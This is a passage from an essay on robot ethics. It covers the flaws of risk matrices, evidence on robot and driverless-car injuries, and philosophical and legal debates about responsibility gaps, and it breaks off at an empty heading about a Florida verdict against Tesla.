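Changing a single guess by one point can also change the order. If the team raises the likelihood of injury from 2 to 3, injury scores 15 and overtakes footage in the simple ranking. Of the 18 one-point changes the scales allow to the severity and likelihood ratings, three put injury first and another four produce a tie for first. Two careful people could easily differ by a point on any of these ratings.

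The ratings don't all estimate the same kind of thing. The likelihood of a leak is a frequency, which the team could in principle check by counting leaks. The 1 for moral status expresses how strongly the team believes that this robot has interests of its own, which they couldn't check by counting, however many robots were sold. Some ratings also overlap. Unclear liability mostly does harm after something else has gone wrong, so its score partly counts injuries and leaks a second time.

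### Faults of risk matrices

Safety engineers often arrange such ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a priority level in each cell. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

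Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score can rank the smaller risk higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that a likelihood of 2 covers chances of 1 to 10 percent a year, a likelihood of 3 covers 10 to 50 percent, and a severity of 3 covers losses from $1,000 to $10,000. A 9 percent chance of losing $9,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6, and an 11 percent chance of losing $1,100 scores 3 × 3 = 9, but the average yearly loss is $810 in the first case and $121 in the second.

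Cox found that when worse harms tend to be rarer, matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Home robots seem likely to fit this pattern, since small intrusions on privacy may happen every day while a serious injury is rare. In the example, the two most severe problems are also the two least likely.

A deeper difficulty is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measured quantities anyway. Suppose the team decides that each grade of severity is twice as bad as the one below it, and relabels the grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order of severity stays the same, but injury now scores 16 × 2 = 32 and footage 4 × 4 = 16. Injury therefore ranks first, which shows that the original ranking depended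 on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Multiplying in a third rating does not help. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which deals with radiotherapy, used a method that multiplies three ordinal ratings. According to its appendix, averaging several assessors' ratings is not justified, and multiplication can give too much weight to middling ratings, especially compared with severe but rare harms. Emotional dependence comes first in the three-way ranking for this reason. It is rated 3 on everything, while injury has the highest severity on the list but low ratings for the rest.

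Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reviewed 24 problems with risk matrices and concluded that fully quantitative assessment should replace them. This is good advice where data exist. A manufacturer can estimate how often an arm will hit someone and how hard, and can give a range when it isn't sure. But Winfield and colleagues note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much or depending on it, and that psychological harm varies between cultures and individuals. If the team scores only what it can measure, it may leave these hazards out of the comparison. Making up probabilities for them would produce a result that looks more exact than a matrix but is based on no better information.

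### Why the exercise can still be worth doing

People who use matrices often defend them on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. In the home-robot example, one engineer may rate the likelihood of injury as 2 because she imagines an able-bodied owner, while another rates it as 3 because he imagines someone who falls easily. They might not have noticed this disagreement without having to choose a number. They also learn that they need to find out which kind of owner the robot will have, since the order of the first two problems depends on it.

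This benefit depends on having enough time to talk. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) presents ethical risk assessment as a chance for people with different knowledge to test general principles against their judgments about particular cases. It adds that, in the experience of at least one of its authors, design reviews rarely leave time for this. A team that fills in the grid in twenty minutes will get a ranking without finding out why its members disagree.

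I think the better defense is that assessors can find good remedies without a reliable ranking. The fictional bear should have encryption and a data logger whether hacking ranks first or fourth. Cox's criticism supports this approach, since he showed that the categories in a matrix are not a sound basis for dividing money among remedies. Spending should depend on how much harm a remedy prevents for its cost, and a cheap remedy for the fourth problem may be a better purchase than an expensive one for the first.

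Remedies can be expensive. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether companies could adopt every remedy an assessment suggested and still earn an adequate return. They add that it may be no loss if an unethical product becomes less marketable, citing My Friend Cayla, a doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons.

Suppose the home-robot team starts with the inexpensive changes. It adds a camera shutter and keeps footage inside the house, which reduces the likelihood of a leak from 4 to 2. Limiting the arm's speed reduces the likelihood of injury from 2 to 1, and adding a data logger reduces the likelihood of unclear liability from 3 to 2. When the team multiplies severity by likelihood again, footage and liability score 6 each and injury scores 5. Emotional dependence still scores 9 because the team had no inexpensive fix for it, so it now ranks first. The team should also check whether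 the shutter creates new hazards, since a robot that steers by its camera can't detect the owner's feet when the shutter is closed.

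## Should physical safety come first?

People disagree about much of ethics, but almost nobody thinks robots should be free to injure people, which makes physical safety an obvious candidate for first priority. Asaro (2006) took a similar position in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, arguing that a robot ethic should above all prevent robots from doing harm, and only secondarily settle the moral status of robots, resolve moral dilemmas or choose between moral theories.

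### Preventing harm before settling theory

Asaro argues that robots already in use or under development raise practical problems now, whereas a robot that is a full moral agent, answerable for its own choices, will be hard to build for the foreseeable future. Philosophers have no single accepted moral theory and only a few accepted norms, so engineers who waited for agreement would wait indefinitely. They don't have to wait, because the law already deals with harm from complicated products and organizations. In Asaro's view, courts do a fairly good job of deciding who is responsible without first deciding what moral agency is. Whether they can do so for robots is a question about liability. Asaro also expected legal requirements, before anything else, to compel engineers to build ethical robots.

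His example is an automated car. It needs sophisticated sensors and software, but he called it "morally simplistic" because nobody should get hurt if engineers design it well and it works as designed. The engineers don't need to give it an ethical theory or have one themselves.

Another of his examples shows that harm prevention can do without theory only when protecting one person doesn't leave another worse off. A hospital robot dispenses drugs that run short during an epidemic. It can serve whoever comes first or compare patients' needs. Either way, treating one patient leaves another without medicine, and reasonable people disagree about who should get it. Asaro accepted this, and pointed out that a robot programmed with the hospital's existing policy enforces the morality of that policy.

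Asaro also defined harm broadly, to include harm to people, to the robots themselves, to property, to the environment and to people's feelings. A robot that insults its owner or scratches the floor does harm by this definition. Nearly every problem in roboethics then involves harm, since leaked footage humiliates people and losing a robot companion can grieve them. So his argument ranks practical work above theory, but it doesn't rank injuries above privacy or dependence.

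If harm means only bodily injury, the rule does rank the problems, but Asaro's reasons don't support it, because courts also handle property damage and defamation without an agreed moral theory. Better reasons to put bodily injury first are that it is often permanent and that people need a working body for most of the other things they value. People also agree more about what counts as an injury. Whatever their moral theory, they will agree that a fracture is one, but they may disagree about whether a robot harms a man by not flattering him, because that depends on what they think he is owed.

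### Strict priority or heavy weight

A rule can put safety first in two ways. Under lexical priority, other values only break ties between equally safe options. Designers can instead give safety much more weight than other values, while still letting a large enough loss of freedom outweigh a small gain in safety.

Suppose a care robot looks after an 84-year-old man who is unsteady on his feet. In this invented example, he falls twice a year if the robot leaves him alone, once every two years if it walks beside him and offers an arm, and never if it straps him into a chair all day. Under the strict rule, the robot should use the chair, because no amount of freedom can outweigh preventing one fall every two years.

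Now suppose the designers weight safety heavily instead, and treat one fall as being as bad as 100 days in the chair. Over a year, leaving him alone causes 2 × 100 = 200 units of harm, walking beside him causes 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the chair causes 365, so the robot should walk beside him. The chair would be the best option only if one fall were worse than two years (730 days) strapped into it.

A defender of the strict rule can reply that restraint is itself harmful. The man's muscles will waste, he may get pressure sores, and he will be miserable. But if misery counts as harm, the designers have to decide how much misery is as bad as a broken hip, and the strict rule was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. If only bodily harm counts, a robot could remove most of it by exercising his legs and shifting his weight, and the strict rule would then favor keeping him in the chair again.

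The strict rule also makes it hard ever to consider a second value. A machine that moves always poses some risk, and its designers can nearly always reduce that risk further by making the machine slower or weaker, until it is useless.

A more workable rule is to require a set level of safety before anything else counts, and to weigh any further safety against other values. This threshold keeps the strict rule's most attractive feature, that a company can't make up for a robot's dangerous arm by making its conversation pleasant. The rule of thumb in BS 8611, that a robot should pose no more risk than a person doing the same task, could serve as the threshold. The level should probably depend on who bears the risk. The man can accept some danger of falling in order to walk to his kitchen, but he can't accept danger on behalf of a visiting granddaughter whom the robot might knock over.

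### Deaths and injuries at work

The longest records of harm from robots come from factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each case, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of the deaths, and in 78 percent a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often when someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

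Layne thought his search had probably missed some deaths, because it relied on the right words appearing in short descriptions. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists under "robot" a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and one who died of natural causes.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

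A larger study, *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), also covers minor injuries. It identified 1,076 claims, each checked by three reviewers. About 85 percent involved a week or less off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for nearly half of the $8.3 million total cost, so the number of injuries is a poor measure of how much harm they did. The label "robot-related" is broad, since a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining one's back while loading parts for a robot.

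The number of claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable count of workers, so they couldn't calculate injury rates. Their data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Temporary staffing agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. Temporary workers often know the workplace less well and get less safety training.

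Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, researchers who studied American workplaces from 2005 to 2011 estimated that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. The benefit may take time to appear, as Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries in which injuries rose during the first years of robot use and fell later. A rule that counts only the harm robots do, as Asaro's wording suggests, would reject a robot that injures one worker but prevents injuries to ten others. Safety is a better goal if it means reducing all injuries, including those not caused by robots.

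These studies provide little evidence about humanoids or home robots, because they cover people at work and none uses data from after 2022. The best-known recent safety dispute over a humanoid concerns a danger that may not have injured anyone. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company. He alleged that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it fired him for poor performance.

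Even a full list of humanoid accidents would be hard to interpret at this stage. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size models for commercial and professional work in 2025. If those robots seriously injured one person per thousand robots each year, there would be only about seven cases a year. Recalls can't substitute for injury counts, since a company can recall a product before it hurts anyone or fail to recall one that has already hurt someone.

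### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide much better evidence, at least for one company. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, so independent checks are valuable.

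Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out such a check in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, they read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without drivers, and compared the result with police records from the same urban areas for 2021 to 2024.

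| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes | Human injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The Austin result is based on very little driving. The comparison is also rough in places because Waymo served only part of each urban area, and the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland. But studies using other methods, including insurance claims, point in the same direction.

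The injury figures somewhat overstate how safe the cars are for passengers, because about half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty and had no one inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect using crashes from all the companies that file federal reports. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 percent of those involving human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raises the first figure to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap.

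None of this shows that the cars kill fewer people. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, through March 2026, reporting 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. The reported difference is 47 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. This is stronger evidence about severe harm, though it comes from Waymo.

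The results can't be extended to other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' vehicles crash (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their driverless mileage. This should be an early safety measure, since it would cost the companies little and regulators can't compare fleets without it.

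### The Cruise case

Companies also write the crash descriptions these studies depend on. Jang gave a language model the descriptions of 26 crashes in which point-of-contact data showed that the driverless vehicle had struck the other party. The model identified the driverless vehicle as the striking party in only 7. Some of the misses may be the model's error, but Jang also found that its answers tended to follow the operators' framing.

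A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how much a company's account can matter. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, a routine meant to make the situation safer. The car dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

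The crash supports Asaro's view that an automated car can be morally simple. The car needed to detect the person under it, and a better moral theory would not have helped because there was no dilemma to resolve. The routine was sensible for most collisions and caused harm only because the car had misclassified this one. Engineers who add a safety function therefore have to consider what it will do when the robot misclassifies its situation.

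Cruise then failed to fully disclose the dragging to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits that month, the company recalled its fleet, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case is a good reason not to rely entirely on companies' own reports. It is little help in estimating how often such cars hurt people, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Asaro wanted robot ethics to stop robots from doing harm and people from escaping responsibility. The two aims were hard to separate here, because regulators need to know about such accidents to prevent more of them.

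### What standards and law cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including tools, fences and the work people do nearby. The new edition includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and adds requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety.

That earlier guidance included limits on how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of the body. The pressure limits come from tests that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. The limits are useful in a factory but a doubtful guide to what a toddler or a frail 85-year-old can withstand.

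The safety standard for homes is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that help people move, and machines that carry them. It excludes toys and medical devices, such as robot teddy bears and surgical robots. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally. Suresh and colleagues observe that robot safety standards still focus mainly on manufacturing, and recommend developing standards for service industries.

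Robots that balance on legs don't fit the older standards well. When a factory arm detects a fault, it can cut power to its motors and hold still with its brakes. A humanoid that cuts its power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. An ISO group is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, and it must define a safe stop for them.

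ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. If a machine relies on machine learning for a safety function and its behavior can change as it learns, the manufacturer will need an outside body to assess it. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine, so European safety law has moved some way toward Asaro's wide definition of harm. The regulation doesn't cover road vehicles such as driverless taxis, which have their own rules.

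Both the regulation and the new ISO 10218 treat some security flaws as safety problems. This makes sense for any machine that can hurt people, because an intruder who can change a robot's commands may also be able to change its speed limits. One remedy is to build the most important limits into hardware that the robot's ordinary software can't override.

### Whether safety needs more help

A serious objection to putting safety first is that all these committees and regulators already work on it, so additional people may do more good elsewhere. The Ohio figures lend this some support, since claims fell while ordinary safety work continued. The remedy for many factory deaths is also well known. Layne recommends that workers shut off and lock out a robot's power before they reach into it. An ethicist has little to add, except perhaps to ask why employers don't always make sure this happens.

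Insurers have a financial reason to measure danger, and they have the data to do it for driverless taxis. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison covering 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population. But the paper is about how to price liability when a fleet moves into conditions its record doesn't cover, and a company launching its first home robot has no record.

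The reply to the objection is that older test methods don't suit robots that learn their behavior and work in open settings. A traditional factory arm repeats a programmed path inside a fence, so engineers can list most of what it will do and test each item. Engineers don't write out a learned controller's behavior case by case. The controller may respond well to a thousand arrangements of furniture and badly to the next one. In a home, it would face new arrangements every day, along with pets and visitors.

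*TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 tests of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in unscripted simulated traffic. The module received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects but still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Simulators that rely on predefined cases struggle to estimate such a rate. The figure applies to one module in one simulator, not to commercial fleets, but it shows that good perception isn't enough for safe driving.

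Testing on real roads takes a very long time. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of driving m million miles without one is e^(−rm), which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3/r. At the human rate of 0.022, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. Waymo has driven farther than that, but over several years in which it kept changing its software. A maker of home robots can't collect nearly this much evidence before launch.

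The reply is weaker for robots that are physically incapable of doing much damage. If a small robot's motors can't exert a dangerous force, its maker can show that it won't crush anyone without having to predict its decisions. Limiting force works less well for robots that need strength or weight to do their job. A robot that can lift a patient can also drop one, and a car has to be heavy. Extra safety research is therefore likely to do the most good for powerful machines that have learned behavior and work around the public, and much less for fenced factory arms.

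Some safety work is ethical as well as technical. Engineers can measure how much force a robot's arm exerts on a child's hand, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the child should bear so that her grandfather can have help getting out of bed.

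## Must responsibility be settled before robots are deployed?

When a robot injures someone, people want to know who is to blame and who will pay. Some philosophers argue that if the robot learns from experience, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, companies that deploy such robots expose people to injuries for which nobody will answer, which would be a reason to settle responsibility before deploying them.

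### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, published the best-known version of the argument in 2004. It has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns during use can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
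3. They therefore lack control over what it does.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for the harm it causes.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thought that learning machines disrupt this arrangement because nobody can write a complete manual for them. He imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that tries different gaits and learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. Sony's engineers didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

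Matthias described programmers gradually losing control. A programmer who writes each instruction can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its trainer can test but can't read. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, reduces control further if it continues during use. Errors are then part of how the machine works, because it can't discover better actions without trying some that turn out worse.

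The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. Sony wouldn't control each stride of the dog, but it would decide whether to sell a dog that experiments with its gait around children, and how fast the motors let it run. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that an elevator company might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without adequate warnings. He also argues that society can't do without learning machines, which is more plausible for planetary rovers than for toys. Many robots stop learning before they leave the factory. Their makers still can't list everything the robots will do, but they can test a fixed version and decide whether it is good enough to sell.

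### Why training can't guarantee behavior

Testing has limits. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) asked whether a manufacturer could ever guarantee that a trained robot will behave as intended. They began with the most demanding theory of successful learning, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner meets the PAC standard if, with high probability, the rule it learns from examples is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.

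In the simplest version, the robot chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and keeps one that fits all of its m training examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting them all, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule survives is therefore less than N × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the robot needs

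m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples. If a robot arm has a million candidate rules for deciding whether a person's hand is out of the way, 18,421 examples are enough to be 99 percent sure that it errs at most once in a thousand decisions.

An arm that makes 50 such decisions a day could still make about 18 mistakes a year. In the theory, a mistake that leaves the arm waiting needlessly counts the same as one that crushes a finger. Marino and Tamburrini stressed that the guarantee doesn't prevent the rare errors from being disastrous.

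The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a manufacturer often can't check. The examples must be correctly labeled and must come from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet in use. One of the candidate rules must be at least close to the right one, which is hard to establish when nobody can state the right rule. (Marino and Tamburrini's example was recognizing tigers in photographs.) And some kinds of rule that are easy to state, such as "stop if A and B are true, or if C and D are", belong to classes that no efficient method can learn to this standard if it has to give its answer as a rule of the same form, given a widely accepted assumption in computer science. (A method that may give its answer in another form can learn this particular class.)

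Engineers usually train a system on some examples and test it on others. But a system can fit both sets well and still do badly on new cases, a fault known as overfitting. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment in which overfitting reduced the accuracy of one learning method by 10 to 25 percent on most problems. Good test results are evidence of how a system will perform only if the test cases resemble the ones it will face, and more testing of the same type can't establish that they do.

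### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini therefore accepted Matthias's second step, that nobody can fully predict what a learning robot will do. They rejected his conclusion because the law often holds people liable for things they didn't control. Parents can be liable for damage done by their children, pet owners for damage done by their pets, and factory owners for what their workers do. Under an old legal maxim, *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, whoever receives the benefits of an activity should also bear its burdens. By that principle, a company that profits from selling learning robots is an obvious candidate for liability.

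On this view, lawmakers need to decide which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to distribute the cost of compensation, but they don't need to trace each accident to a blameworthy choice. This seems right about compensation, but it leaves out moral responsibility, which Matthias mostly treated together with legal liability. Marino and Tamburrini separated the two and dealt with liability. A mother whose child has been hurt may be compensated and still want to know whether anyone did wrong.

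### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the debate had conflated several types of responsibility. They distinguished four gaps, which the table illustrates with hypothetical robots.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A delivery robot causes a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
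| Moral accountability | Someone who can give reasons to the people affected | A nurse can't tell a patient why the lifting robot refused to help him up |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A city can't explain whom its patrol robots stop, because a contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that her robot's side effects are not her concern |

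Only the first of these is Matthias's gap, and machine learning is only one cause of it. Large organizations have long caused harms to which many people contributed and for which no one person deserves much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A driverless car adds more contributors, since its behavior may depend on a manufacturer, several software suppliers, a licensing agency and data from other cars.

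The fourth gap is about the future, while the other three are about past harm or decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into ignorance of one's duties and inability or unwillingness to fulfill them. It may be the most useful of the four for deciding priorities because closing it can prevent accidents. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, take up the four gaps and likewise concentrate on the duties of people, from designers to everyday users, throughout a robot's life, rather than on making the robot itself responsible.

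### Too little responsibility or too much

Other philosophers, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that robots create a new gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Tigard's reasoning as two cases. If we can trace a harm to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, then nobody is a suitable target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

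In a related argument, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that society accepts occasional bridge collapses even when everyone involved took reasonable care. They argue that it can accept the same from robots if engineers have made failures as rare as is technically feasible and no group bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have had centuries to work that out for bridges, but there is no agreement yet on how much testing is enough for a home robot with a learned controller, so a jury has little to compare the maker's conduct with.

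Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people. He thinks people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful truck driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgment of his part in it. If the truck drives itself, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers may all owe the parents something similar.

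Kiener is probably right that people can owe an explanation without being at fault, and this makes the moral accountability gap look smaller than the culpability gap. But if forty people owe the parents an answer, each may expect someone else to give it. Kiener acknowledges that having so many accountable people is hard to deal with in practice. A company could make this easier by naming, before it sells the robot, the person who will speak to victims.

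### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good, such as those that arise when machines make tragic choices. In a tragic choice, moral considerations conflict and any decision leaves something to regret, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People who make these choices suffer for it, and others often blame them unfairly. A machine could make the choice without distress, but people get this relief only if they don't insist on finding someone to blame for what the machine chose.

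He limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines we have good reason to think reliable, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. He suggests that if a delegated choice does unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without holding any individual liable.

Danaher also discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that if a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing up its resources themselves, it is hard to see why they should escape responsibility by handing the job to a machine. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be, as when two sides in a dispute go to an arbitrator. This answer seems fair if the managers chose the machine openly and checked how it weighs patients' needs. But few robot accidents involve tragic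 choices. Danaher's argument does not excuse the maker of a robot that drops a patient, because the robot was not weighing one person's interests against another's.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

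Her idea fits a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fairly well. An Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

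Only the employee was convicted, though she and Uber were both at fault. She had been looking at her phone instead of the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never requires intervention. Federal investigators listed the company's weak risk assessment and oversight among the causes.

Regulators have a practical reason to assign responsibility before robots are deployed. Otherwise, it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident, who is often the person least able to improve the design. This pattern is called the "moral crumple zone."

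### Incentives and compensation

The strongest case for settling responsibility first is that doing so can help with many other problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more easily designers, operators and regulators can avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful. Liability has a similar effect on companies. Suppose a $200 sensor would prevent one injury for every 1,000 home robots sold, and each injury does $500,000 of harm. The sensor prevents $500 of expected harm per robot. A maker that has to pay for all of the harm will install it, but one that expects to pay for only a third would save about $167 in damages per robot, less than the price of the sensor, and will leave it out.

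These incentives are weaker for some problems because they depend on victims who know they have been harmed and can prove it. A broken arm is easy to prove, but a man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends since he got a robot companion may never connect the two, and a lawyer would struggle to put a price on his loss. Liability also does little to restrain a startup that would go bankrupt after its first large judgment, unless the law requires it to carry insurance.

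The case against waiting rests on Asaro's argument that courts don't need an agreed moral theory to assign responsibility. He points out that courts routinely order corporations to pay for the harm their products do, even though corporations aren't moral agents in the way people are. He also warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes American judges doing roughly what he recommends in cases about self-driving cars, where they treat the car as an object and divide the blame among the driver, the company and others in the supply chain.

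Asaro's argument doesn't support deploying robots before any question of responsibility is settled. An injured person needs to know whom to sue, and that party needs the money to pay. Someone must also have a duty to investigate the fault and correct it before it hurts someone else. A legislature can settle these matters without deciding whether Matthias or Kiener is right about blame.

### European and British law

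Member states must write the European Union's new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state has passed its own law, so victims in a state that misses the deadline may have to rely mainly on the older rules.

Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Software counts as a product. The preamble covers Matthias's type of case directly, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that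 proving it would be excessively difficult.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to careless users. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue anyone whose fault in making or using an AI system had harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone whose home robot leaks humiliating footage therefore has to rely largely on privacy law and on national rules about fault, which differ between countries.

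Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. Each authorized self-driving car must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that answers for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for bad driving while the car drives itself, but must take over if the car gives proper warning. This comes close to Asaro's 2006 claim that the designers of an automated driver take over the responsibility a human driver used to have. The Act also guards against a moral crumple zone, at least in criminal law. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

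The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, a rule regulators would want after the Cruise case. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act covers only road vehicles, and Britain has no similar law for robots in homes or on sidewalks.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

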